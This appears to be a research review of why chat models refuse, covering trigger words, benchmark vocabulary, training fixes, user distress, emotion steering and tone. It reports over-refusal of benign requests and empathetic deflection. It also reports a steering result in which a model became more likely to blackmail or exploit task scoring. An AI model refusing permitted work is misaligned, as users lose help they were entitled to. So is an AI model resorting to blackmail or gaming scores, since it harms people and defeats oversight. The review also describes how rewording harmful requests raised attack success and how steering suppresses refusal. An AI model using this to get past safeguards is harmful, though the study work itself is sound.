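The top ten words from the second scan, mostly sexual terms and slurs, also ranked in the top 0.2% of the first. Words for weapons and drugs may matter mainly when the rest of the request already sounds suspicious. The second scan was less reliable than the first, giving high scores to "proteins" and "phytoplankton", which did not make the model refuse.

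The eight models ranked the words differently. The other seven models' rankings had correlations of 0.36 to 0.76 with Qwen3.5-4B's, but 60 words were in the top 1% for all eight.

The scores also predicted how often models refused. The researchers added 40 words from across the ranking to new requests that Qwen3.5-4B refused about half the time. Half of these requests were harmless. Words from the bottom 1% lowered the refusal rate by 16.5 percentage points, and words from the top 1% raised it by 36.7. In the other seven models, the gap between the top and bottom groups was 32 to 71 points.

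### Where ordinary swear words fall

No all-purpose swear word is in the top ten of either scan. Zhang and colleagues give no percentile for such words. They mark 561 words from a published list of "bad words" on a chart of the scores, but that list mixes swearing with slurs and sexual terms. They released the full rankings, so other researchers can look up individual swear words.

The highest-ranked words suggest that a word's subject affects refusals more than its rudeness. They include "infanticide" and "antisemitic", which are formal words for grave subjects, and "erotic", which is not rude but names a kind of content that many chat models avoid. Slurs fit either explanation because they are offensive and signal hatred of a group.

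### Misread content or an alarming word

The most striking result on harmless requests is similarly ambiguous. Zhang and colleagues added the ten top-ranked words from the second scan to 20 ordinary requests that Qwen3.5-4B had refused less than 1% of the time. The model then refused 26% to 58% of the time, depending on the word, which was on average 37 percentage points more than with neutral words. But in 98.6% of the refusals, it treated the added word as part of what the user wanted. If someone asks for a story and then adds a word for child sexual abuse, the model may reasonably suspect that the story is meant to be about that. Such a refusal may not be a mistake, and if it is, the model has misread the content of the request.

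Two other findings support this reading. When the researchers added a word for a writing style, the model usually answered in that style, so it was treating the last word as an instruction. The internal direction also depends on context. XSTest's harmless and harmful questions often share the word "kill", yet the direction separated the two sets with an AUC of 0.94 to 0.998, which a detector that reacted to the word alone could not do.

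Some evidence points the other way. In a separate conversation, the researchers asked Qwen3.5-4B to name the word that someone had inserted by accident. Even for requests where it named the word with over 90% probability, the inserted word raised refusal by 19 to 33 points. The model could recognise that the word did not belong, but the original conversation contained no instruction to ignore it.

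Replacing a word is a better test than adding one, because the request can keep its meaning. The researchers took harmless OR-Bench requests that a model refused, found the word that contributed most to the internal shift, and replaced it with a milder synonym. This lowered refusal rates by 3 to 28 points across the eight models. Replacing an unimportant word changed them by at most 2 points.

However, some synonyms also changed the meaning of the request. Two further language models compared the versions, and the stricter one classified only 61% as equivalent. Among the requests that both models classified as equivalent, the reduction in refusals was 2 to 16 points. No people checked the synonyms. This smaller range is the study's best estimate of how much wording affects refusals when the meaning stays the same. It also shows that replacing one word would not reverse most refusals of these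 requests.

The choice of synonym mattered less than the choice of word to replace. In a later run, replacing the top-ranked word with a random milder synonym lowered refusal by 4 to 24 points, and using the lowest-scoring synonym lowered it by only another 2 to 8 points.

Replacing one word also made models less likely to refuse harmful requests. The refusal rate fell by 8 to 23 percentage points, or by 1 to 10 points where both models classified the meaning as unchanged. The share of responses that a guard model classified as harmful rose by at most 4 points, so most of the requests that were no longer refused did not get harmful answers.

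None of these experiments changes the emotional tone of a request. The added words mostly name harmful acts or sexual subjects, but a request can express anger or distress without naming either. A test closer to Gröndahl and colleagues' curse-word test would add a swear word to a harmless question as an intensifier and compare refusal rates with and without it.

### Vocabulary in safety tests

If single words affect refusals, then a model's score on a safety test depends partly on the test's wording. Golchin and Wetter (2026) make this argument in *Intent Laundering* about AdvBench and HarmBench, two widely used collections of harmful requests. They found that the requests overuse words and phrases with openly negative connotations, including some that express a wish to avoid getting caught. Few people with bad intentions would write like this, since it makes a refusal more likely.

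The collections are also repetitive. Over 45% of AdvBench's 520 requests are near-copies of others at a strict similarity threshold. At a looser threshold, only 11% are unique, compared with 94% of an equally large sample of school maths problems. A model that has learned to refuse one request will probably refuse its near-copies, which inflates its score.

Golchin and Wetter then rewrote the requests to remove the alarming language while keeping the harmful intent. The average attack success rate across ten models rose from 3.9% to 87.5% on AdvBench and from 10.6% to 79.1% on HarmBench. The models included Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, both since superseded.

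This supports the view that the original scores overstated the models' safety. It is weaker evidence that individual words caused the refusals, because the rewriting changed more than vocabulary. Zhang and colleagues changed only one word in each harmful request and saw much smaller effects. A rewritten request may also be harder to recognise as harmful for reasons unrelated to tone.

Over-refusal tests have a similar weakness. Cui and colleagues used a model to write OR-Bench's requests and told it to avoid reassuring words such as "legal" and "safe". Allowing those words might have changed the refusal rates for the same tasks. Zhang and colleagues recommend that safety tests control for vocabulary, which would also make it easier to compare models on different benchmarks.

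### Refusing to clean up hateful text

Moderators and researchers sometimes want a model to rewrite an abusive post in neutral language, a harmless task even though the post is toxic. *Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models* (Im, Yuan and Färber, 2026) tested nine models on this task with toxic posts from three English datasets, including the Davidson tweets. Refusal rates ranged from about 3% to 32%. They were highest on HateXplain, which contains the most words naming social groups, and larger models did not consistently refuse less. The rates count answers that included the rewrite but added moral advice, so the share of requests that produced no rewritten text was lower.

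The refused posts generally had higher toxicity scores than their dataset's average. Swear words appeared in about half of the refused posts from the Davidson data, 60% from a second dataset and 20% from HateXplain. Im and colleagues conclude that swearing matters less than toxicity.

The swearing figures do not establish this, because the study gives no matching figures for all the posts in each dataset. If half of the refused posts contain swearing, then swearing is overrepresented among refusals if a third of all posts contain it, but underrepresented if two thirds do. The toxicity scores also came from a version of Detoxify, and classifiers of that kind give higher scores to text with profanity, so a high score may partly reflect the swearing it is supposed to be compared with.

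The results for target groups are more informative because they do include a baseline. For each category c, the researchers calculated

R_c = (share of refused posts in c) / (share of all posts in c).

A ratio above 1 means that models refused posts in the category disproportionately often. The ratio was 1.63 for nationality, 1.49 for religion and 1.36 for political ideology, but 0.81 for gender and sex. These ratios do not control for how abusive the posts were, so part of the difference could be because posts about nationality or religion were more abusive.

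Refusal rates also varied by language. Gemma 2 refused over 40% of the Spanish posts, while GPT-4o mini refused only 0.44% of the Chinese ones. Im and colleagues therefore tried translating English posts into Chinese, having GPT-4o mini rewrite them, and translating them back. On HateXplain, this reduced refusals from 11.8% to 1.1%. The method does not make the model better at telling a harmless task from a harmful one. The researchers suspect that the low refusal rate in Chinese reflects weaker detection of harm, and they advise caution in using the method.

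### Training on the harmless parts of harmful requests

Developers have tried to prevent these errors by changing the examples used in safety training. In *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) observe that a harmful request also contains harmless material. For example, a request for help with a fake testimonial video includes the phrase "can you help me" and the idea of making a video. If the training example pairs the whole request with a refusal, the model may learn to associate these harmless parts, which they call refusal triggers, with refusing too.

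In one experiment, GPT-4o removed the harmful part of each training request and kept the rest. A model trained only on refusals refused all of these harmless versions, up from 4% before training. It still refused 96% of versions that GPT-4o had reworded so freely that some original details were gone.

Developers usually limit this effect by adding harmless requests with helpful answers. Training then minimises

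L = α · (loss on harmful requests) + (1 − α) · (loss on harmless requests),

where α sets the balance. Xue and colleagues suggest that general-purpose harmless examples are too different from the harmful ones to break the association. They replaced about 22,000 general examples with 248 based on the refusal triggers. The table shows the results for a version of Llama 3 that other developers had altered to remove most refusals.

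| Test | Before safety training | General examples | Matched examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| General chat requests refused | 5.0% | 57.2% | 21.1% |
| School maths problems refused | 0.0% | 95.8% | 1.0% |
| Database tasks refused | 0.8% | 99.1% | 5.4% |
| OR-Bench hard subset refused | 16.8% | 99.9% | 59.2% |
| Harmful requests answered (SORRY-Bench) | 85.7% | 1.4% | 8.0% |

The matched examples clearly helped, but the comparison overstates their benefit, because few developers would release a model that refuses 96% of school maths problems. The paper also states that the method brings refusals below the level before safety training, but this happened in only two of 20 comparisons, and on the hard subset of OR-Bench the refusal rate more than tripled. The measurements rely on stock refusal phrases, so they miss refusals worded in other ways.

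The loss in safety was larger with reinforcement learning, where the model trained on matched examples answered 25.3% of SORRY-Bench's harmful requests, compared with 8.2% for the one trained on general examples.

### Leaving out the refusal sentence

Kim and Kim changed the answers in the training data instead of the requests. A typical answer to a harmful request opens with a stock sentence of refusal and then explains the danger. They trained versions of Llama-3.1-8B on the same 256 harmful requests, paired with different parts of these answers, and on 1,024 ordinary examples. The table gives the share of requests that each version then answered. OKTest is another set of harmless requests that sound dangerous.

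| Training answers | Harmless, XSTest | Harmless, OKTest | Harmful, AdvBench | Harmful, MaliciousInstruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal sentence and explanation | 39% | 41% | 2% | 2% |
| Refusal sentence only | 48% | 44% | 3% | 2% |
| Varied refusal sentences and explanation | 55% | 55% | 2% | 2% |
| Polite opening and explanation | 44% | 46% | 2% | 4% |
| Explanation only | 71% | 60% | 2% | 6% |
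| Explanation that names the requested act | 80% | 72% | 4% | 5% |

Leaving the refusal sentence out of the training data raised the share of harmless XSTest questions answered from 39% to 71%, and naming the requested act in the explanation raised it to 80%. The model also answered harmful requests slightly more often. On four sets of requests written to get around safeguards, the version trained only on explanations did about as well as the version trained on complete refusals.

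The polite opening, "Thank you for asking!", contains no refusal but did almost as much damage as the refusal sentence. Repeating any fixed opening after harmful requests seems to encourage the model to rely on superficial cues, which would also explain why varying the refusal sentence helped.

Kim and Kim then examined which words in harmless questions most influenced the model's first word. After training with refusal sentences, the main influence was an isolated risky word in 61% of the XSTest questions they inspected and a meaningful part of the question in only 9%. After training on explanations alone, the main influence was a meaningful part of the question in 99%. They inspected only 79 XSTest questions by hand, but a difference this large is unlikely to be due to chance.

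### Teaching a model that sensitive words can be harmless

Liu and colleagues designed their repair for reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering. It trains the model to answer harmless requests that contain the words with the most influence on its refusals. To find these words, they hide each word x_i in a harmful request and see how the probability of the original refusal changes:

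sensitivity(x_i) = | average over t of [log P(y_t | request without x_i) − log P(y_t | full request)] |,

where y_t is the t-th word or word fragment of the refusal. A separate part of the training hides the formatting markers around the user's message and rewards the model for giving the same safe answer without them.

The table shows results for a 7-billion-parameter model after reinforcement learning. The first column averages refusals over XSTest, OKTest and a third set of harmless requests.

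| Training | Harmless requests refused | Harmful requests blocked |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.7% | 46.4% |
| Ordinary safety training | 74.3% | 99.9% |
| Full repair | 31.0% | 97.1% |
| Repair without the harmless examples | 70.0% | 99.3% |
| Repair without the formatting step | 28.7% | 98.4% |

The harmless examples produced nearly all of the reduction in over-refusal. The formatting step slightly increased it, but made the model's defences depend less on the markers. The full repair also raised the miss rate from 0.1% to 2.9%. In a model twice the size, over-refusal fell from 42.3% to 20.3% and the miss rate rose from 0.5% to 5.0%.

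Including harmless examples at all mattered more than finding exactly the right words. When the experiment used ordinary fine-tuning, examples built around the most influential words reduced over-refusal from 48.7% to 28.0%, while examples built around randomly chosen words reduced it to 35.3%. The random words reduced safety more, though, as the model blocked 80.2% of harmful requests, compared with 85.9% with the influential words.

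## Distressed users and refused benign requests

Unlike the word tests above, *EmoRSS* (Miao, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested how chat models treat upset users. The study gave two small models each request in a calm and a distressed version. Both models refused more harmless requests when the user sounded distressed, although for one the increase was only three requests out of 128.

### The same request, calm and distressed

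Miao and colleagues took 512 requests, half benign and half harmful, from four existing test sets, including XSTest and OR-Bench. They put a distressed or calm first-person statement in front of each request and left the request's wording unchanged. In a distressed statement the user might feel "overwhelmed by anxiety", while in the calm counterpart the user remains composed. The 48 pairs of statements express distress in six ways, including bodily sensations, confused thinking and short, agitated sentences. A person and GPT-4o rated the distressed versions 2.73 points higher on a five-point distress scale. In a sample of 64 complete pairs, the ratings showed no change in what the user wanted or whether the request was harmful.

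Half the requests were used to develop a repair and the other half to test it. Distress raised the refusal rate on benign requests from 18.23% to 21.35% on Llama-3.1-8B and from 5.73% to 22.92% on Qwen3-8B. These rates give equal weight to three test sets of unequal size. The percentages correspond to the following numbers of refused requests.

| Benign requests from | Total | Llama, calm | Llama, distressed | Qwen, calm | Qwen, distressed |
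|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JailbreakBench | 32 | 10 | 11 | 2 | 8 |
| XSTest | 32 | 3 | 5 | 1 | 9 |
| OR-Bench | 64 | 9 | 9 | 5 | 10 |
| All | 128 | 22 | 25 | 8 | 27 |

The result for Llama could easily be chance. Even if only three requests changed and all became refusals, changes would all go in the same direction by chance a quarter of the time, as often as three coin tosses all land the same way. The increase for Qwen is too large to explain this way.

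The calm versions also begin with a statement about feelings, so the study compares distress with declared calm rather than with a request that mentions no feelings. Most of the distressed statements name a feeling, which gives the model information about the user as well as setting a tone. Miao and colleagues do not report refusal rates for each of the six kinds of statement, so it is unclear whether agitated phrasing would have the same effect without words such as "anxiety".

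### Comfort in place of an answer

One OR-Bench request is for advice on writing a fictional narrative that resembles a deception. When the user claimed to be calm, Llama gave eight steps, from laying a foundation to editing the draft. When the user made the same request but reported racing thoughts and deep distress, Llama refused and suggested talking to a mental health professional or a trusted person.

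An empathetic deflection is a less obvious refusal, in which the model acknowledges the user's feelings and offers comfort but never addresses the request. Miao and colleagues identify such replies with two labels from the classification of refusals in *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026). One label records whether the reply does what the user asked, and the other records whether it expresses understanding or concern. An empathetic answer does both, while a deflection does only the second.

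In a further test, Miao and colleagues had Qwen rewrite each distressed request so that the emotion was part of the request instead of a separate opening statement. The table shows how the unmodified models replied to benign requests of each type.

| Reply | Llama, separate statement | Llama, woven in | Qwen, separate statement | Qwen, woven in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 68 | 56 | 49 | 8 |
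| Empathetic answer | 30 | 27 | 61 | 78 |
| Empathetic deflection | 5 | 34 | 10 | 36 |
| Explicit refusal | 25 | 7 | 8 | 2 |
| Total | 128 | 124 | 128 | 124 |

When the distress was written into the request itself, Llama left 33% of the requests unanswered and Qwen 31%, mostly by deflecting. People probably write more like this than in the two-part format of the main test. But there were no calm versions of the rewritten requests for comparison, so distress may not have caused all of these failures. The quality check covered the strength and position of the emotion, but not whether the rewrite kept the original question. If Qwen's rewrites turned some questions into pleas for support, comfort was a reasonable response to them.

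The table also shows that the headline refusal rates include some replies that answered the request. The rates come from a rule that counts a reply as a refusal if a stock phrase such as "I'm sorry" appears near the start, even if the reply then answers in full. The rule counted 27 of Qwen's replies to distressed users as refusals, but only 18 replies in the table lack an answer, so at least nine of the 27 did answer. Miao and colleagues did not sort the replies to calm requests into the table's categories. If the eight replies to calm requests that the rule counted were Qwen's only failures on those requests, distress raised the share of unanswered requests from about 6% to 14%, a much smaller increase than in the headline figures.

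### Measuring and subtracting the shift

Miao and colleagues propose a repair called EmoRSS, short for emotion-induced refusal subspace steering. It uses activation steering, so it doesn't change the model's weights.

The method starts by finding a direction in the model's internal states that is associated with refusal. At each layer, the researchers trained a probe to predict from the state h, just before the first word of the reply, whether the model would refuse a calm request. They chose the layer where the probe worked best (layer 22 in Llama and layer 25 in Qwen). If β is the probe's list of weights and S contains the standard deviation of each number in the state, the refusal direction is

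w = S⁻¹β / ‖S⁻¹β‖.

Dividing by S converts the weights back to the scale of the original states, because the probe was trained on standardised numbers. Dividing by the length of the result gives w a length of 1. The distance that distress moves a request towards refusal is then

Δq = w · (h_distressed − h_calm) / σ,

where σ is the standard deviation of w · h across calm requests. The average shift for benign requests was 0.16 on Llama and 0.21 on Qwen. Harmful requests barely moved (−0.04 and 0.01).

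Other research suggests that refusal involves several directions, so Miao and colleagues extended w to a refusal subspace. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that approximates each state as a combination of a few features from a list of 16,384. Each feature j has its own direction φ_j and a strength z_j that varies between texts. The subspace consists of all combinations of the 32 feature directions closest to w or −w.

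They next measured how much distress changed the strength of each of these features, averaged over the calm and distressed pairs in the development half, and converted the result back into a vector:

v = s · Σ_j mean(z_j,distressed − z_j,calm) · φ_j.

The constant s restores the original scale. During use, EmoRSS subtracts a multiple of this vector from the state just before the reply begins:

h′ = h − ρv.

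With ρ = 1, it subtracts the shift at its measured size. This directly changes only the part of the state inside the subspace, which should limit damage to the model's other abilities. Subtracting the entire difference between distressed and calm states in Llama instead reduced benign refusals to 1.56%, but it also reduced accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge and reasoning, from 58.4% to 24.1%, slightly below the 25% expected from guessing among the four options.

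### Testing the causal claim

The best results required much more than the measured shift, with ρ set to 20 for Llama and 10 for Qwen.

| Measure | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Benign calm requests refused, no steering | 18.23% | 5.73% |
| Benign distressed requests refused, no steering | 21.35% | 22.92% |
| Same, measured shift subtracted (ρ = 1) | 20.83% | 18.75% |
| Same, strong steering (ρ = 20 or 10) | 7.29% | 7.29% |
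| Benign calm requests refused, strong steering | 4.17% | 6.25% |
| Harmful distressed requests answered, no steering | 0.00% | 0.52% |
| Same, strong steering | 0.00% | 2.08% |
| MMLU accuracy, no steering | 58.4% | 65.0% |
| MMLU accuracy, strong steering | 60.3% | 61.5% |

If the measured shift caused the extra refusals, subtracting it once should remove many of them. On Llama, the subtraction lowered refusals by 0.52 percentage points, or one OR-Bench request, which is about a sixth of the increase under distress. On Qwen, it lowered refusals by 4.17 points, about a quarter of the increase, while a control that used 32 randomly chosen features lowered them by 1.57 points.

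A more sensitive measure supports a modest causal effect. Miao and colleagues measured how strongly each model favoured refusal words over compliance words as the first word of its reply. On a logarithmic scale, distress raised this preference by 0.73 on Llama and 3.23 on Qwen. Subtracting the measured shift reduced the increase to 0.61 and 2.09, while the random controls made it slightly larger. The chosen features capture only 30% of the shift along the refusal direction on Llama and 59% on Qwen, so removing them could not be expected to cancel the whole effect.

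The large improvements at 20 and 10 times the measured size are weaker evidence about distress, because pushing any model hard enough away from refusal should make it refuse less. That seems to be most of what happened on Llama. Strong steering brought its refusals of distressed requests well below the original rate for calm ones, but it also cut refusals of calm requests from 18.23% to 4.17%. The effect on Qwen looks more specific to distress because its refusal rate for calm requests hardly changed, though it had refused only eight calm requests to begin with. Miao and colleagues describe the stronger settings as amplified steering and warn against treating them as an exact cancellation of the emotional shift.

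Strong steering still has some practical value. Under the fuller classification of replies, it raised the number of distressed requests answered from 98 to 112 on Llama and from 110 to 119 on Qwen. It did little to reduce deflections when the distress was woven into the request, with counts going from 34 to 33 on Llama and from 36 to 31 on Qwen. This may be because a deflection contains no refusal for the method to suppress.

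The side effects differed by model. Llama answered no more harmful requests than before, and its MMLU score rose slightly. Qwen answered four harmful requests instead of one, and its MMLU score fell by 3.5 points, which is unlikely to be chance on 1,000 questions. Its score for summarising news articles stayed about the same (27.1, compared with 27.0). With 32 to 64 requests in each subset, one request can change a subset's rate by 1.6 to 3.1 points, so the results on harmful requests in particular need a larger test.

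Another option is to remove the emotion from the text. Miao and colleagues had each model restate the request in neutral words and then answer the restatement. Refusals of benign requests fell to 12.50% on Llama and 3.64% on Qwen, but Qwen then answered 7.81% of the harmful requests. Almost none of the answers still acknowledged the user's feelings.

### When concern is proper caution

A user's distress can change what counts as a safe answer. A question about the maximum dose of a painkiller is routine from a parent with a sick child, but worrying from someone who says they can't go on. *Safe for Whom?* (2025) found that advice for highly vulnerable users scored about one point lower on a seven-point safety scale when the evaluation took their circumstances into account.

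The fiction request is different because withholding advice about plot and character does not make a distressed writer safer. The model could have expressed concern and answered the question, as both models often did with other requests. Miao and colleagues' raters checked only a sample for cases where distress changed the risk, so a few of the refusals they counted as errors may have been reasonable.

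Refusing to engage with a user is usually a poor form of caution, even when the user is in real danger. In *Risk and Refusal*, Goel, Shimgekar and colleagues (2026) gave eight models social media posts that expressed suicidal thoughts or described self-harm. Llama-3.1-8B refused or merely deferred to others in 9.5% to 18.9% of cases, depending on the dataset. To find out why, they computed a refusal direction from ordinary harmful and harmless instructions that didn't mention suicide. The direction predicted which posts Llama would refuse, and removing it nearly eliminated the refusals. Llama apparently refused posts from people in distress partly through the same mechanism it uses to refuse harmful requests.

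However, the replies did not become safer. Goel and colleagues tested the removal on Reddit posts, including every post Llama had originally refused, and checked the replies for 29 faults, such as ignoring what the person said or giving inaccurate information. The share of replies with at least one fault rose from 48.2% to 71.9%, and fewer replies named the risk of suicide. Replies became riskier in five of the six combinations of model and dataset. Since EmoRSS also works by suppressing refusal, a lower refusal rate alone would not make it safe for users in crisis.

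Written guidance from clinicians worked much better. It told the models how to acknowledge the disclosure, check on immediate safety and point to suitable support. On the same Reddit posts, combining this guidance with labels describing each post cut Llama's refusals from 34.0% to 0.5% and the share of faulty replies to 2.8%. The size of this improvement is uncertain because a language model applied the checklist and some of the researchers developed both the checklist and the guidance. Nobody measured whether the replies helped the people who wrote the posts.

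Caution should also be proportionate. Mental health first aid guidelines for laypeople recommend professional help when symptoms last a long time or disrupt daily life. In *Please Reach Out*, Benson, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) wrote 840 short messages covering 42 symptoms of depression and anxiety at four levels of severity. All eight models they tested recommended professional help far more often for a mild symptom than for none, but many responded inconsistently to further increases in severity. Every model recommended help to someone whose energy had "not changed much". Instructing the models to play a fictional character cut referrals by more than half in most of them, and significantly reduced referrals even for severe symptoms. Benson and colleagues do not treat more referrals as better, but both results suggest that models often respond to signs of distress without accounting for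 its severity.

People who use chatbots for support describe both helpful and harmful caution. *Beyond the Single Turn* (Tang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 32 users and 21 mental health professionals and interviewed 16 of them. One user mentioned that a single drink now made him tired, and felt "infantilized" when the chatbot told him to see a doctor. Another was angry when ChatGPT told him to seek help but later decided it had been right. The professionals generally supported referrals to human care, but one warned that a depressed person might conclude from a refusal that "even the AI doesn't want to help me". The sample is too small to show how common these experiences are.

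A model may also become more cautious when the user expresses no distress. Yildirim (2026), in *Differential Harm Propensity in Personalized LLM Agents*, gave models harmless multi-step tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 refused 27.8% of them, 38.1% when the user added a bland description of their job and hobbies, and 46.0% when the description also mentioned a mental health condition. The sentence about the condition was calm, so the subject of mental health may account for some of the effect that Miao and colleagues attribute to emotion. In most models the increase in refusals was modest, and not all of the differences were statistically reliable.

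### Raising arousal inside a model

Distress combines unpleasant feelings with high arousal. In *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) changed a model's internal states directly and found that increasing arousal made it refuse less, although one might expect the opposite from Miao and colleagues' results.

They began with 211,225 short texts, each labelled with one or more of 27 emotions or as neutral. For each emotion, they subtracted the model's average state on neutral texts from its average state on texts with that emotion. They then asked the model to rate each emotion word for pleasantness (valence) and activation (arousal), and looked for two axes along which the emotions' positions matched these ratings. To steer the model, they added a multiple α of the valence or arousal axis to its state at every layer and every word.

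The table shows the effect of arousal on Llama-3.1-8B's replies to the harmful requests in HarmBench.

| Arousal dose (α) | Probability of a refusal word first | Requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| −0.30 | 96.8% | 93.5% |
| −0.10 | 92.5% | 90.0% |
| 0 | 89.6% | 86.5% |
| +0.10 | 86.0% | 82.5% |
| +0.30 | 65.4% | 59.5% |

Refusals of harmless requests followed the same pattern. At α = −0.45, they rose from 20% to 86% on OKTest and from 8% to 86% on XSTest. Random directions had almost no effect. Changing valence also affected refusals, but less consistently.

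The largest effects are the least reliable. At α = +0.45, refusals on HarmBench fell to about 5%, but arousal steering of this strength broke 29% to 71% of the model's outputs, depending on the test and direction. Strong negative valence steering broke 84% to 94%. A garbled reply may count as a non-refusal without helping anyone do harm. The smaller effects at strengths up to 0.20 are better evidence, because steering in either direction broke fewer than 2% of outputs. The Qwen3-14B result is also better evidence, because strong steering lowered refusals from 89.5% to 67.0% while breaking only 0.5% of outputs.

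### Lexical mediation

Sun and colleagues attribute these effects to what they call lexical mediation. Models tend to begin refusals with a few stock words, such as "I", "can't" and "sorry", and helpful replies with words such as "Here" and "Yes". In Llama, 83.4% of refusals began with "I", compared with 4.6% of other replies. If refusal words lie in the unpleasant, low-arousal part of the model's representation of emotion, lowering arousal makes them more likely, and the rest of the reply tends to follow from the opening. Refusals can therefore increase without the model judging the request to be more dangerous.

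To test this, they froze the scores of 21 such words after the first word of the reply, so that the model could no longer adjust them as it wrote. Without steering, this reduced refusals from 86.5% to 26.0%, while freezing 21 random words had no effect. The model therefore relies on these words to refuse.

It is less clear that emotion affects refusal mainly through refusal and compliance words. With the scores of these words frozen, lowering arousal slightly (α = −0.10) still raised refusals from 26.0% to 44.0%, a bigger increase than without freezing. The frozen scores came from the steered model, so some of the effect may have passed through the first word. In the averages Sun and colleagues report, the two groups of words differ about three times as much in valence as in arousal, yet arousal controls refusal more consistently. The angle they report between the groups points mostly along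 the arousal axis, which does not fit those averages. Sun and colleagues say that other mechanisms may be involved.

### A model's state and a user's tone

These results are compatible with the finding that models refused distressed users more often, because steering and a user's tone affect a model differently. Steering changes the state from which the model writes, and Sun and colleagues confirmed that higher arousal made the model's own text sound more emotionally intense. A user's tone is part of the model's input, and a model can process a frantic message and still reply calmly.

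The arousal axis may also be a poor measure of how agitated a text is. Across 44,728 English words, human ratings had a correlation of 0.71 with positions on the valence axis, but only 0.23 with positions on the arousal axis. When Sun and colleagues put sentences about misfortune in front of requests, the model's state moved towards lower valence and lower arousal. The sentence that caused the largest shift raised refusals by 30%, a change in the same direction as Miao and colleagues found. However, these sentences describe misfortunes that happen to the model, such as "Your career is completely ruined", so they do not express the user's feelings either.

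Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic found internal representations of 171 emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5, though they do not claim that Claude feels these emotions (described in Goldenberg, 2026, *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*). According to *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026), the model represents the current speaker's emotion separately from the other speaker's. A model could therefore register a user's desperation without the same state governing its reply.

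*Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that Sofroniew and colleagues also steered Claude with these concepts. Adding "desperate" made it more likely to blackmail someone or exploit flaws in a task's scoring, and adding "calm" made both less likely. These experiments show that emotion concepts can influence a model's conduct, but they don't show how the model treats a desperate user. Measurements of arousal are also uncertain. In *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, Hollowell (2026) reproduced the valence axis in an open model but found a matching arousal axis only under some conditions, and did not count it as replicated.

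Neither Miao and colleagues nor Sun and colleagues separated the user's emotion from the model's own state. A direct test would measure the model's representations of both on matched calm and distressed requests, then alter only the representation of the user's emotion and see whether the refusals change.

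## Polite, fearful and hostile wording of harmful requests

If distress can make a chat model refuse a harmless request, a pleasant or vulnerable tone might make it answer a harmful one. In one comparison of eleven tones, fearful and curious versions of harmful requests succeeded slightly more often than the originals, polite versions slightly less often, and hostile versions much less often. The study's headline figure is far larger than these differences, partly because of the method used to count successes.

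### Eleven tones and sixteen models

Panda and Rai (2025), in *Say It Differently*, took 512 harmful requests from three datasets and rewrote each in eleven tones. One set of rewrites used a fixed phrasing for each tone, and GPT-4.1 wrote the other set freely. Sixteen chat models received both sets and the original requests. GPT-4.1 also judged whether the replies were unethical, and agreed with human annotators on 92.5% of a sample of 400.

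The table gives the attack success rate for each tone across all models. The last row is the average of the sixteen models' rates for the original wording.

| Tone | HarmBench | MultiJail | JailbreakHub |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curious | 13.8% | 6.9% | 12.2% |
| Fearful | 13.2% | 6.9% | 12.8% |
| Compassionate | 12.2% | 6.7% | 11.3% |
| Sad | 9.8% | 5.2% | 11.1% |
| Polite | 7.8% | 4.4% | 11.7% |
| Flattering | 7.3% | 5.1% | 12.2% |
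| Desperate | 4.7% | 4.0% | 11.4% |
| Hostile | 4.4% | 3.9% | 10.7% |
| Threatening | 2.8% | 3.2% | 9.7% |
| Scolding | 2.7% | 2.6% | 10.4% |
| Passive-aggressive | 2.3% | 2.7% | 10.6% |
| Original wording | 10.4% | 4.9% | 32.1% |

Requests that were merely polite succeeded less often than the originals on all three datasets. Flattery also succeeded less often than the original wording on HarmBench, even though affectionate words can lower a text's toxicity score. The four tones with the lowest success rates on HarmBench were all antagonistic, so trying to bully the models did not make them more compliant.

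On JailbreakHub, the rewritten prompts did far worse than the originals in every tone. The dataset contains prompts people had shared online to get around safeguards, and rewriting them probably removes part of what made them work.

### How the study arrived at 57 points

Panda and Rai report that changing the tone of harmful requests raised attack success by up to 57 percentage points. The largest increase was for Llama-3.2-3B, whose attack success rate on HarmBench rose from 7.0% to 64.5% with the free rewrites. Across the sixteen models, the average rate rose from 10.4% to 36.1% with the free rewrites and to 19.8% with the fixed phrasings.

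In these figures, a request seems to have counted as a success if any of its eleven versions worked, while the original wording had only one chance. The figures cannot be averages over the eleven tones, because no tone exceeded 13.8%. Panda and Rai interpret the increase as showing that "at least one linguistic style" gets past a model's defences. All the models' HarmBench rates are also multiples of 0.5%, as they would be if each of the 200 requests counted once.

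Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, call this kind of comparison "apples-to-oranges". If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^K.

With p = 10% and K = 11, the chance of at least one success is 69%, even if tone has no effect. Real attempts are not independent, but repetition can still raise the success rate substantially. When Chouldechova and colleagues sent unaltered harmful requests to Llama 2 7B 50 times each, at a setting that makes replies highly variable, 83% of the requests succeeded at least once. An earlier study had reported 31% for a single attempt.

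Panda and Rai used a setting that makes replies as predictable as possible, so repeating a request would have changed little. A fair control would have been eleven neutral paraphrases of each request, with success counted the same way.

The rates for individual tones are easier to compare with the rate for the original wording, because neither is based on eleven attempts per request. On HarmBench, a curious tone raised the rate by 3.4 points and a fearful one by 2.8, while a threatening tone lowered it by 7.6. These rates combine fixed phrasings with free rewrites, and the free rewrites may have had larger effects.

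The small overall changes are also the net result of larger changes in both directions. Requests reworded in a curious tone succeeded 13.8% of the time, and 9.0 of those percentage points came from requests that had failed in their original wording. If the figures all cover the same requests and models, the curious tone also lost 5.6 points from requests that had originally succeeded. The threatening tone gained 1.1 points and lost 8.7.

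### Tone and implied purpose

A fearful rewrite may suggest that the writer wants to avoid a danger, a compassionate one may suggest that they want to help somebody, and a curious one may suggest that they only want to understand. An innocent purpose is part of a request's content, so a model that responds to it is not reacting to tone alone. The purpose may be false, and the answer may be just as dangerous. Panda and Rai instructed GPT-4.1 to preserve the meaning of the requests, but it may not always have done so.

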